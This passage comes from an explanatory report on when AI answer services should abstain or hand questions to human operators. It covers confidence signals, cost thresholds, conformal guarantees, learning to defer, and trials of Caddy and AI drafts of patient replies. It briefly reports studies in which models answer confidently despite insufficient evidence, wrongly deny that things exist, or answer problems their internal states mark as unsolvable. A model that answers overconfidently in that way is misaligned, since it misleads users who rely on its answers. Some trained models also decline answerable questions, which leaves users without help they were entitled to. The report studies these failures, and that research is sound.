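**Retrieval scores** need no extra computation, because the search has already produced them. If even the best chunk has low similarity to the question, the knowledge base probably doesn't cover the topic. A high score shows only that the topic matches. Thakur and colleagues also wrote 300 questions about things added to Minecraft after the cutoff of their wiki copy, so that no passage could answer them. Each question began with a short scene from the game. For 71% of the questions, the top five passages included one that the scene came from, which was closely related but didn't answer the question. When the team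 removed the scenes, all ten models they tested correctly abstained more often.

Hybrid search can make the score even less informative. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way of merging the keyword and meaning-based lists, gives a chunk 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adds the two. A chunk that comes first in both scores 2/61, or about 0.033, whether it matches the question perfectly or is only the best of a poor set. A service has to keep the original similarity scores if it is to warn of a poor match.

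**Sufficient context** is a judgement of whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if at least one plausible answer follows from it. If someone asks which country Ali lives in and the passage places Ali in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so it can work on live questions. Applied strictly, this test should mark the context for the winter fuel question as insufficient, since neither the guidance nor the user gives a total income.

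Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its instructions, matched human labels of whether passages were sufficient to answer a question in 93% of 115 difficult cases. That figure measures how well it judges passages, not how well it predicts whether an answer will be right. Models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, sometimes by drawing on training and sometimes by guessing right on a yes-or-no question. They also got some questions wrong when the passages were sufficient. A service that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would discard many correct answers and still send some wrong ones.

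Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judgement with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical formula that predicts errors. On one set of questions, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of them, its answers were over five percentage points more accurate with the combination than with confidence alone. For the smaller Gemma model on a harder set, adding the judgement made no difference.

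**Agreement between repeated answers** relies on the tendency of guesses to vary. The service puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the writing, and compares the results. Comparing the wording would be misleading, because two sentences can mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning and then measures how spread out the groups are:

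H = −Σ p × log₂ p

In a simple version, p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the service asks the winter fuel question ten times. Five answers say the user can keep the payment, three say it depends on total income, and two say the user must return it. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is about 1.49. If all ten say the user can keep the payment, even in different words, the entropy is 0.

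Low entropy is weaker evidence of correctness in RAG than when a model answers from memory, because every answer is based on the same passages. If those passages omit the rule about other income, all ten answers may contain the same mistake. Generating several answers also multiplies the cost and may add to the wait, which already averages 10.7 seconds at GOV.UK Chat.

**Stated confidence** takes less work to obtain, since the service just asks the model how sure it is. Older models were badly overconfident. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, tested GPT-4 on factual questions without documents. It got 49% right but expressed uncertainty about only 19% of its answers, and about 45% of the answers it was certain of were wrong. Warning a model that it would be punished for false certainty made it more cautious, sometimes excessively. With the warning,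 Llama 2's confident errors fell from 55% of all answers to 18%, but it expressed uncertainty about 69% of its answers and got fewer right.

Recent work with a small model is no more encouraging. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from memory, then gave it retrieved passages and let it revise. Revision corrected 9–13% of all answers and made about 3% wrong that had been right. The team then asked the model how likely each first answer was to be right, and kept the likeliest ones unrevised. This gained less than 0.1 percentage points over revising everything. Larger models may judge their own answers better, but a service should test this on its own questions before relying on it.

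**A second model** can check the draft against the question and the passages. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a version of the same small model to predict whether a revision would help or do harm. It let through 94–96% of the helpful revisions, but also 38–46% of the harmful ones. Such a checker is useful, but it would miss a large share of the errors.

Some published figures for AI judges look much better because the judges' task is easier. Thakur and colleagues used one to label each response as an abstention, a denial or an attempted answer, and it agreed with most of their human annotators on 96% of 70 responses. On correctness, their AI judges agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, but those judges had a reference answer to compare with, which a live service doesn't have.

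Checkers also raise false alarms. Joren and colleagues gave an older model the correct answer to each question and had it judge whether the passages supported that answer. It recognised only 73% of the cases in which people had found the passages sufficient. If a service sent an operator every answer that such a checker marked as unsupported, the operator would have to review many good drafts.

### Why a model answers when it should abstain

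Joren and colleagues found that models often abstained less when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. Much of that fall is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the context was insufficient, and the team suggests that having any passages makes a model more confident.

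Thakur and colleagues could separate the two effects, because their 300 unanswerable questions had no answer in the documents and, for models trained before the new material appeared, none in memory either. They tested 27 models, some of them in two settings:

| What the model received | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
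| Five passages from one search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| One search, and up to two more if the model asked for them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search made correct abstention much more common. For example, when a model is asked about copper horse armour, a page listing leather, iron, gold and diamond gives it evidence that copper is missing. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because most of the abstentions that disappeared in the earlier study were on questions that had answers.

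Extra searching undid part of the gain and improved accuracy by less than one point. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstention, as did adding query rewriting and reranking, which many services use to improve their answers. Each search raises the chance of finding something similar enough to be mistaken for the missing fact. For example, when asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search, but after more searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer.

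Related passages can also lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In the revision experiment, about 6% of correct first answers overall became wrong after retrieval. When none of the passages contained the right answer, the figure was 16.5% with one search method and 21.1% with another that included reranking. Better reranking may supply wrong passages that are more convincing. Ni and colleagues saw a cruder form of this in older models, which often accepted a document's answer even after the researchers had replaced it with the word "Tom".

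### Whether newer models abstain better

Newer models answer more questions correctly, so they have fewer occasions to abstain, but most of the evidence suggests that they are poor at abstaining when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often answer a problem even when their internal states indicate that it can't be solved.

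In October 2026, Thakur and colleagues reported that, among 27 models, correct abstention had no significant association with release date (ρ = −0.16, p = 0.42) or with size, although larger models were clearly more accurate on answerable questions. Several recent models tended to deny that the thing in the question existed. For example, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore give no protection, but the armour gives four points. The equivalent on GOV.UK would be telling someone that a new benefit doesn't exist.

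This finding has three limits. The study counts a denial as a failure, and the result for release dates changes if denials count as abstentions. Nobody told the models that the game might contain newer items, and telling them might prevent some denials. The team also chose its models partly by cost, so the strongest systems of late 2026 could do better.

Training models specifically to abstain helps them handle unanswerable questions, but it can also make them decline answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a small model trained to abstain and explain why could match or beat much larger ones on unanswerable questions. In the Minecraft tests, another specially trained model, Trust-Align 3B, raised correct abstention from 36% to 89%, but it attempted only 44% of the questions that had answers. A strict instruction has a similar effect. *RefusalBench* (2025) alters passages so that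 models should refuse questions they had previously answered correctly. When Thakur and colleagues borrowed its instruction to answer only from the passages, models declined many questions they could have answered. A service therefore has to test a new model on both answerable and unanswerable questions before switching to it.

### Errors that leave no signal

Suppose GOV.UK still had a page with last year's income limit, and the search found it. The page would be very similar to the question. The context would count as sufficient, because Joren and colleagues deliberately defined the term to include passages that contain a wrong answer. Ten attempts would produce the same answer, the model's confidence score would be high, and a second model would confirm that the citation supports the draft. All of these signals compare the draft with the passages or the model with itself, so none can show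 that the page is wrong.

A correct page can lead to the same kind of error if it applies to someone other than the user. The capital gains answer might have happened this way, though LITRG doesn't identify the cause. Gifts between spouses are generally free of the tax, and a model that read only that rule could apply it to a sister. A benefit that exists in England but not in Scotland can also cause this error if the passage omits where it applies and the user doesn't say where they live.

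A service can prevent some of these errors by keeping its documents and search index current. GOV.UK's publishing system sends each new or changed page to the assistant's search index, so the index shouldn't hold old copies for long. But if the rules change and nobody edits the page, the index keeps the outdated version. To catch such pages, a service can record an owner and a review date for each document and treat an overdue review as a warning that the document may be out of date.

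Otherwise, only someone who already knows the correct answer can catch the error. The surgeon who changed three days to two weeks in the hair-washing example didn't need to consult the hospital's documents. If those documents gave three days, the draft would have passed every automatic check.

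## When a question should go to a person

At best, the warning signals let a service estimate how likely a draft is to be right. Whether a 90% chance is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much better a person would do, and how much that person's review would cost.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that the AI's answer to a particular question is right, and h the chance that an operator's answer would be. E is the cost of a wrong answer. H is the cost of a human answer, including the operator's time and any harm from the wait. Sending the draft has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Handing the question over costs H, plus (1 − h)E because operators make mistakes too. The draft is at least as cheap when (1 − p)E ≤ H + (1 − h)E, which rearranges to:

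p ≥ h − H/E

The threshold is the operators' accuracy minus the cost of a human answer divided by the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose operators are right 97% of the time and a human answer costs £6. If a wrong answer costs £100, the threshold is 0.97 − 6/100 = 0.91. If a wrong answer costs £2,000, the threshold is 0.967.

The threshold never rises above h, however serious an error would be, because handing a question to someone who is less likely than the AI to get it right only adds errors and expense.

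Delay can lower the threshold even when the stakes are high. If a patient with a painful eye has to wait until morning and the wait raises H to £200, the threshold at E = £2,000 falls to 0.87. The service could also send the draft immediately and alert an operator.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces research on such rules to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. The usual form of Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a fixed loss c to a handoff, so the software should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. The rule above splits c into the cost of the operator's work and the risk that the operator is wrong.

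### Adding a check by an operator

An operator can also check the draft instead of writing a new answer. Let R be the cost of reading the draft and d the detection rate, the share of wrong drafts that the operator notices. If the operator corrects every error they notice, and the corrections add no cost, checking has an expected cost of R + (1 − p)(1 − d)E.

Take R = £2, d = 0.4 and E = £100, with h and H as before. A human answer then costs £9 in all, £6 for the work and £3 for the 3% risk of error. For a draft with p = 0.92, sending it unchecked costs £8 and checking it costs £6.80, so checking is best. Comparing the three costs at every p gives two thresholds:

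- Checking beats sending the draft unchecked when p is below 1 − R/(dE), which is 0.95.
- Checking beats a new human answer when p is above 1 − (H + (1 − h)E − R)/((1 − d)E), which is about 0.883.

The service should therefore send drafts above 0.95 unchecked, have operators check those between 0.883 and 0.95, and replace the rest with human answers. The middle band shrinks quickly if operators notice fewer errors:

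| Detection rate | Human answer below | Check between | Send unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.767 and 0.971 | 0.971 |
| 0.4 | 0.883 | 0.883 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.933 | 0.933 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | never | 0.91 |

The band disappears when d falls to R divided by the full cost of a human answer, which here is 2/9, or about 0.22. Below that, a check costs more than the errors it prevents, and the service returns to the single threshold of 0.91.

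These figures overstate the benefit of checking. If correcting a draft costs as much as any other human answer, the band at d = 0.4 narrows to between 0.890 and 0.945. It narrows further if operators sometimes introduce errors into correct drafts.

### Turning a confidence score into a probability

The rule needs a value of p for each question, but the software produces only a score. To find out what the scores mean, a service has to mark a sample of the AI's answers. Suppose it marks 1,000 and finds 100 wrong:

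| Confidence score | Answers | Wrong | Right in this group | Coverage if the service sends this group and those above | Errors among answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 500 | 10 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 30 | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| Below 0.7 | 200 | 60 | 70% | 100% | 10% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the AI answers without a handoff. Plotting the errors in the last column against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. If the score were useless, the curve would be flat at 10%, because withholding low-scoring answers would remove right and wrong answers at the same rate. A steeper curve means that the service avoids more errors with each handoff.

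The cost rule applies to each additional question, so the threshold of 0.91 should not be compared with the average accuracy shown on the curve. At 80% coverage, 95% of the answers sent are right, but that average includes a middle group of 300 questions whose answers are right only 90% of the time. Because 90% is below the threshold, the service should hand those 300 questions to a person and send answers only for the top 500.

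How well a score separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the subject. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The best general score was agreement between repeated answers. On trivia questions, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On science and mathematics exam questions, it did so only 60% of the time.

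A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Raw scores are often not calibrated. In Kotte's tests, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% across tasks, while the error rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Models were most overconfident on the tasks they most often got wrong.

A service can correct the scale by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed success rates. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) fits this curve with only 100 marked answers. A sample that small gives a rough curve, which matters at this level of accuracy because a success rate of 0.91 means nine errors in 100 answers, while 0.967 means about three.

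Calibration makes a score match how often answers are right, but it cannot make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. The score predicted correctness well on school mathematics but was nearly useless on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the better model, Qwen3-4B, was right only 79% of the time. With a threshold of 0.91, a calibrated service would pass every medical question to a person, while a service that treated full agreement as certainty would send out the unanimous answers, about a fifth of them wrong.

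### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The error rates in the table come from a sample, so the true rates could be higher. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that allows for this. In the version Kotte describes, the service chooses a target, say at most 10% errors among the answers it sends, and an acceptable chance of missing it, δ, also say 10%. It then tries a list of thresholds fixed in advance, strictest first. At each one it takes the error rate among the n marked answers that score high enough and adds a safety margin:

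margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

If the total is within the target, the service moves to the next, lower threshold. It stops when the total exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that passed.

In the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives 2% plus a margin of 5.5%, or 7.5%, which passes. A threshold of 0.7 gives 5% plus 4.3%, or 9.3%, which also passes. Sending every answer gives 13.9% and fails, so the service uses 0.7. If the target were 5%, even 0.9 would fail. To certify a 5% target with this margin, a service needs about 600 answers above the threshold, all correct, although Kotte also tests methods that need less data.

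The guarantee allows at most a 10% chance of picking a threshold whose true error rate is above the target. It covers the average over all answers sent rather than each individual answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a related method, whose guarantee does not make each answer certain. If 5% of the answers sent concern dosage and half of those are wrong, they add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, and the service can still meet its target.

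Some error targets require handing many questions to a person. If the AI's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, the service must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the answers, even with a score that ranks them perfectly. Cutting errors from 10% to 5% therefore requires withholding at least 5.3% of answers. With the imperfect score in the example, the service has to withhold 20%.

When no threshold could be certified for Kotte's models, the usual reason was a high overall error rate. At target error rates of 20% or lower, the best method certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target. But the certified thresholds were reliable on new data from the same source, where only one of 409 exceeded its target over five repetitions.

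The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same mix as the marked ones, which is hard to maintain in a live service. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting such bounds without stating this assumption. The mix changes when tax questions surge in January, and the link between scores and accuracy can change when the hospital revises its instructions or the service switches to a new model. When Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. These were severe tests, since the models got at least 40% wrong on every new dataset.

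Adjusting the threshold as results come in helps when the data changes gradually. When Kotte split data by publication date or source document, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 cases, and an adjustable one missed in 1. Adjusting the threshold didn't help when the data switched abruptly from one dataset to another. Kotte also proves that if a service gets feedback only on the answers it sent, no method that keeps sending answers can guarantee the target under every change. Such a guarantee also requires feedback on whether the withheld drafts were right.

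A document service can get much of this information with little extra work by keeping the AI's draft whenever it hands a question over, then comparing the draft with the operator's answer. Answers that went straight to users have no operator's answer to compare with, so operators have to mark a random sample of them. Sampling doesn't restore the formal guarantee, but it shows when the old threshold has stopped working.

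### When people find the same questions hard

A service that uses only the AI's confidence to decide which questions go to an operator ignores how operators' accuracy varies between questions. Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be right on each of two questions, an error costs £100, and asking an operator costs £6. Sending the AI's draft then costs £20 on average for either question. Operators are right 97% of the time on the first question, so a human answer costs £9 on average. They are right only 78% of the time on the second, so a human answer costs £28. A single confidence threshold that sends the first question to an operator also sends the second, even though that handoff costs £8 more than sending the draft.

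Learning to defer avoids this by training the handoff rule on the errors of both the AI and the person. Mozannar and Sontag start with examples that have a right answer and an expert's answer. They add one more option, "hand over", to the answers a model can choose from, and train the model to minimise:

loss = −log q(right answer) − [expert was right] × log q(hand over)

Here q is the weight the model gives each option, and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Putting more weight on the right answer always reduces the loss, while putting more weight on "hand over" reduces it only if the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the weight on each answer becomes proportional to that answer's chance of being right, and the weight on "hand over" to the expert's chance of being right. Choosing the option with the largest weight then amounts to comparing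 p with h, and the same calculation can include a cost for the expert's time.

Training one model for both jobs also lets it concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong. In an experiment with small images, crowd workers correctly labeled 91% of cats and 97.8% of horses. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time. A system that estimated the model's confidence and the person's separately, then compared them, reached 95.1%, about the same as the people alone.

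The better system also needed far more human labour, because it left 52% of the images to the software, compared with 79% for the other system. Each error it avoided took about 23 extra handoffs to a person. At £6 per handoff, the extra labour is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about £139. The experiment did not include the cost of human time.

A handoff rule can also spread errors unfairly. Mozannar and Sontag tested such rules on detecting offensive tweets, with a simulated expert equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on others. The software alone had a false-flag rate 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English. Handing tweets over by comparing confidence scores widened the gap to 45 points, although the expert's own gap was only 3. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better on this measure.

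Most document services can't retrain the language model that writes their drafts. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a two-stage method they can use, which keeps the model fixed and trains only the rule for handing questions to a person.

How much a learned rule can gain depends on whether people and AI make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items, the raters were right and the model was wrong, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. But handing over every item the model got wrong would have fixed only a little over a third of its errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models also tended to err together in forecasting, and that giving the model different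 instructions rarely changed this.

Handing the hardest questions to a person can lower accuracy. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), nine people and 29 models answered the same 40 questions about maintaining industrial equipment. The people averaged 45% and the best of them scored 67.5%, while the best model scored 80%. All nine people got the same 12 questions wrong, and a leading model got ten of those right. The panel was small and its members did not need formal credentials, so qualified engineers might do better.

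The questions people can help with may look easy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found 12 questions in a factual search test that people answered correctly and the AI got wrong. All 12 were simple questions that a single search could answer, such as which of the films Catherine Deneuve produced is the oldest.

A surgeon or a document's author knows things the documents leave out, an advantage none of these people had. Mozannar and Sontag call this side information and point out that the hard part is recognising when it matters, since the software has no access to it. A service can learn that its surgeons often correct drafts about aftercare without learning what the surgeons know.

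### Several experts with limited time

With more than one person to choose from, the service compares the AI with each of them. Researchers extended learning to defer to multiple experts in 2023, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) applied this extension to questions whose answer is a passage in a document. Each expert has a penalty for errors and a fixed fee, and the method sends the question wherever the expected total is lowest. When consulting was free, the method and simpler routers both answered 84.2% of questions correctly. When consulting carried a fee, the method gave more correct answers for the money spent. The experts were models specialised in finding such passages, so the result shows that the method takes fees into account, but not whether it can predict people's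 mistakes.

A rule like this can send nearly everything to the best expert. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* notes that a few experts often get most of the questions. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows how to keep each person's share of the work within set limits. The best policy gives each task to the person with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty for using that person's time.

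Suppose the software subtracts a penalty of 0.08 from a surgeon's chance of being right and nothing from a nurse's, then sends each question to whoever scores higher. On a question about eye drops, the surgeon is right 97% of the time and the nurse 92%, so the nurse scores higher, 0.92 to 0.89. On a question about a complication, the surgeon is right 95% of the time and the nurse 70%, so the surgeon scores higher, 0.87 to 0.70. The software finds each person's penalty by raising it whenever they get more than their share of tasks and lowering it otherwise.

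Wu, Kher and Smyth tested this on exam questions with two language models and on noisy images with a human annotator and an image classifier. For every division of the work they tried, assigning work according to the task beat assigning it at random in the same proportions. The pair didn't always beat its better member working alone, because the limits could send tasks to the weaker one. The software also received the right answer straight after each task, which seldom happens in a live service.

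The service described by Saketos and colleagues learns whether a draft was right only after an expert has answered the question. Handing off a question becomes less worthwhile as the queue for experts grows, so the service lowers the confidence a draft needs to be sent without an expert. This design can easily lock in a mistake. If the first few drafts at some confidence level happen to be right, the service starts sending every draft at that level and receives no more expert answers that could show later drafts are wrong.

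Their remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence allows, so the service hands uncertain groups of questions to a person until it has enough evidence. On the medical questions, trusting the score led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as a version of this method. On the mathematics questions, where the score was informative, trusting it was competitive.

Another way to spare experts is to try a stronger model first. In Fanconi and van der Schaar's system, a small model answers first, a larger one takes the doubtful questions, and a person takes any still in doubt. They set the cost of a handoff to a person at a tenth of the cost of an error. In tests of 1,000 questions each, the system had lower total costs than either model alone with human backup on two sets of school science questions and one of two medical sets. The gain on the other medical set was unclear, probably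 because the models' confidence was unreliable there. Both models were small even for 2025, with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a group of AI agents to decide when to ask an expert, rather than setting a fixed confidence threshold. They reward correct answers and apply a small penalty for asking, so the agents learn when asking is worthwhile. The agents see one another's answers, and disagreement can prompt them to ask the expert. On mathematics and other problems, the system outperformed groups of agents working without a person. Some of that advantage may come from having an expert available, so the comparison is weak evidence that the learned rule beats a good threshold.

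### When nobody knows the costs

One objection is that organisations rarely know E or h. No hospital has a price for a wrong answer about hair washing, and few services test their own experts.

Uncertainty about E matters less when errors are expensive. Raising E from £500 to £2,000 moves the threshold only from 0.958 to 0.967, whereas halving it from £100 to £50 lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.85. An organisation can also work backwards from its current practice. A service that sends drafts at p = 0.90 is acting as if an error cost at most H/(h − p), or about £86. Managers who can't put a price on an error can often still say whether £86 is far too low.

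Not knowing h is more serious. If operators are right 90% of the time instead of 97%, the threshold drops by 0.07 at any value of E. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and Fanconi and van der Schaar treat the answer that comes back after a handoff as correct. Many services would do the same, because the expert's reply is the only record they have. With E at £2,000, assuming that experts are always right raises the threshold from 0.967 to 0.997, so the service hands over drafts that were better than the replies that replaced them.

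To estimate h, a service can have two experts answer a sample of questions independently and a third settle their disagreements. This takes expert time, and it misses errors that both experts share. Learning to defer takes even more expert time, because it requires estimating how h varies from question to question. Mozannar and Sontag used 5,000 images with human labels to learn where people went wrong, and a document service may need years to collect that many double-checked answers.

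### Fixed rules by topic

Many services could reasonably skip the estimates and write rules such as "always hand over questions about dosage". Such a rule needs no confidence score or marked answers, staff can understand and audit it, and it works from the first day. It also protects against errors the system makes with high confidence, which no score threshold will stop.

A question's topic helps predict whether a person or the model is more likely to be right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a relatively large share of the questions about deceptive AI were ones that people got right and the model got wrong. For questions about bias and fairness, it was common for the model to be right and people wrong. A sensible rule could send questions about deceptive AI to a person and leave those about bias and fairness to the model, whereas a rule based only on how serious a topic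 sounds might send both to a person.

A fixed rule based on topic treats every question within a topic alike. Mozannar and Sontag tested a similar rule using images and a simulated expert who was perfect on some kinds of image and guessed on the rest. They trained a system to hand over exactly the kinds the expert knew. It was about 1.9 percentage points less accurate on average than learning to defer, because it ignored how sure the software was. The gap could be a different size for document questions and real experts, but the cause would be the same.

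The rule also depends on recognising the topic. "Can I take two of these if it still hurts?" is about dosage but doesn't use the word. If the classifier misses one dosage question in 20, the AI will answer those questions unless the service also has a threshold that catches them.

| Approach | What the service needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule by topic | A list of risky topics and a reliable classifier | Hands over easy questions and misses unusual wordings |
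| Threshold on calibrated confidence | Marked AI answers, and estimates of h, H and E | Ignores where operators are weak |
| Conformal threshold | Several hundred or more marked answers and an error target | The guarantee is an average and lapses when questions or documents change |
| Learning to defer | Right answers, AI answers and operators' answers to the same questions | Needs the most data, including evidence of operators' mistakes |

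A service can begin with topic rules and relax them as it collects evidence. With E at £2,000, the AI should take over dosage questions only if it is right more than 96.7% of the time. While the rule is in force, experts can mark the AI's draft answers. About 90 correct drafts in a row would give 95% confidence that the AI had exceeded that threshold, provided the questions were typical of those to come. If there were an error among them, experts would need to mark more drafts before the service changed the rule.

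## Checking every draft before it is sent

A service that can't yet estimate how often its AI is right can have a person check every draft. This protects users only if that person notices the wrong drafts. Most field evidence on this comes from Caddy, a tool for British advice charities, and from hospitals where AI drafts clinicians' replies to patients.

### How Caddy works

Citizens Advice is a network of 270 local organisations in England and Wales that gives free help with matters such as benefits, debt and energy disputes. Its group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built Caddy because trainee advisers had more hard questions than supervisors had time to answer. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government team, then helped develop a version that other organisations could use.

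Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how advisers use Caddy, a tool that drafts answers for a supervisor to check. When an adviser can't answer a client's question, they type it into the chat program the office already uses. Caddy searches a short list of trusted sources, which in the pilot were GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's knowledge base, and drafts an answer with links. The draft goes to a supervisor, who can add corrections or context before pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it with any additions and explains the answer to the client. Otherwise, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.

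Two people therefore see the draft before its advice reaches the client, but they can catch different mistakes. The supervisor knows the rules but sees only what the adviser typed. The adviser can ask the client for more details, but turned to Caddy because they didn't know the rules. If the answer depends on something nobody has mentioned, such as a pensioner's other income, the supervisor has to realise it matters before the adviser knows to ask about it.

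### What the Caddy trial measured

The first results come from a randomised trial that compared advisers who had Caddy with a control group who did not. According to the government's project page, *Caddy*, 80% of drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision, and advisers received a checked answer in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. The results cover more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used the tool, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

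Both effects on advisers are self-reported. According to UKAuthority, advisers said they were able to resolve the issue, though the project page presents resolved issues as if someone had counted them. An adviser finishing a call can't know whether the benefits office will accept the client's claim. Advisers also knew whether they had the new tool, which may have affected their answers. The ratios are hard to interpret without the starting figures, since "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

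The 80% is the share of drafts that supervisors approved. Stanford Law School treats it as the share of correct answers, but supervisors may have revised sound drafts to add context and approved others that were wrong. The team traced some weak drafts to vague questions and others to the short source list, which didn't always cover specialised benefit and debt cases. The team can address both causes before a supervisor sees a draft by having Caddy ask follow-up questions and by adding sources.

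Accounts of the time saved disagree. According to the project page, Caddy and the supervisor take four minutes to return a checked answer. Stanford Law School adds that response times used to be ten minutes. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News story, says instead that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. These figures can hardly describe the same thing, since a four-minute wait would fill an entire four-minute call. The project page is the best guide because i.AI helped run the project.

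British debt advisers have tested AI drafts for a different task. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports two pilots in which AI wrote more than 500 letters confirming what an adviser had told a client. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. An adviser who took part in the conversation can check the letter from memory, but a Caddy supervisor must know the rule or look it up.

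### Whether Caddy kept the supervisor

Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, because waiting for a supervisor held them up. In March 2025, the Caddy team was considering allowing this for experienced advisers. The team also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review. These answers might later be used in a chatbot for clients.

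Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice was asked at a charity event whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step. In SCVO's *Building Caddy*, Pearson calls the role a crucial safeguard but confirms that the team planned to automate consistently correct answers. i.AI kept the supervisor when it prepared to pilot Caddy in government departments, and a July 2026 archived copy of the project page still says that advisers and supervisors always review the drafts. No published account shows a later version without the check, although an old web page is weak evidence of how offices work now.

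With a bank of vetted answers, an expert has already read the exact text, so the remaining risk is that the client's case differs from the original one or that the rules have changed. With self-approval, the risk is that the person checking the draft is the one who needed help with the question.

### AI drafts of replies to patients

American hospitals have tested drafts on a much larger scale. Patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and the hospital's record system sends each message and some details from the patient's chart to a language model, which drafts a reply. The doctor sees the message with the draft and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank page.

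*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, most of them simulations. Only one counted as a randomised trial, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes later research at NYU Langone Health in New York. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), also later, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks.

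| Where and when | How often clinicians used the draft | Time | Length of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego, 2023 (Tai-Seale and colleagues) | Not among the main outcomes | Reading 21.8% longer, writing not significantly changed | 17.9% longer |
| Stanford, 2023 (in Hu and colleagues' review) | 20% | No change in reading or writing | Not given in the review |
| NYU Langone, 2023–24 (NYU Tandon) | 19.4% | 331 seconds with the draft, 355 without | Clinicians preferred shorter drafts |
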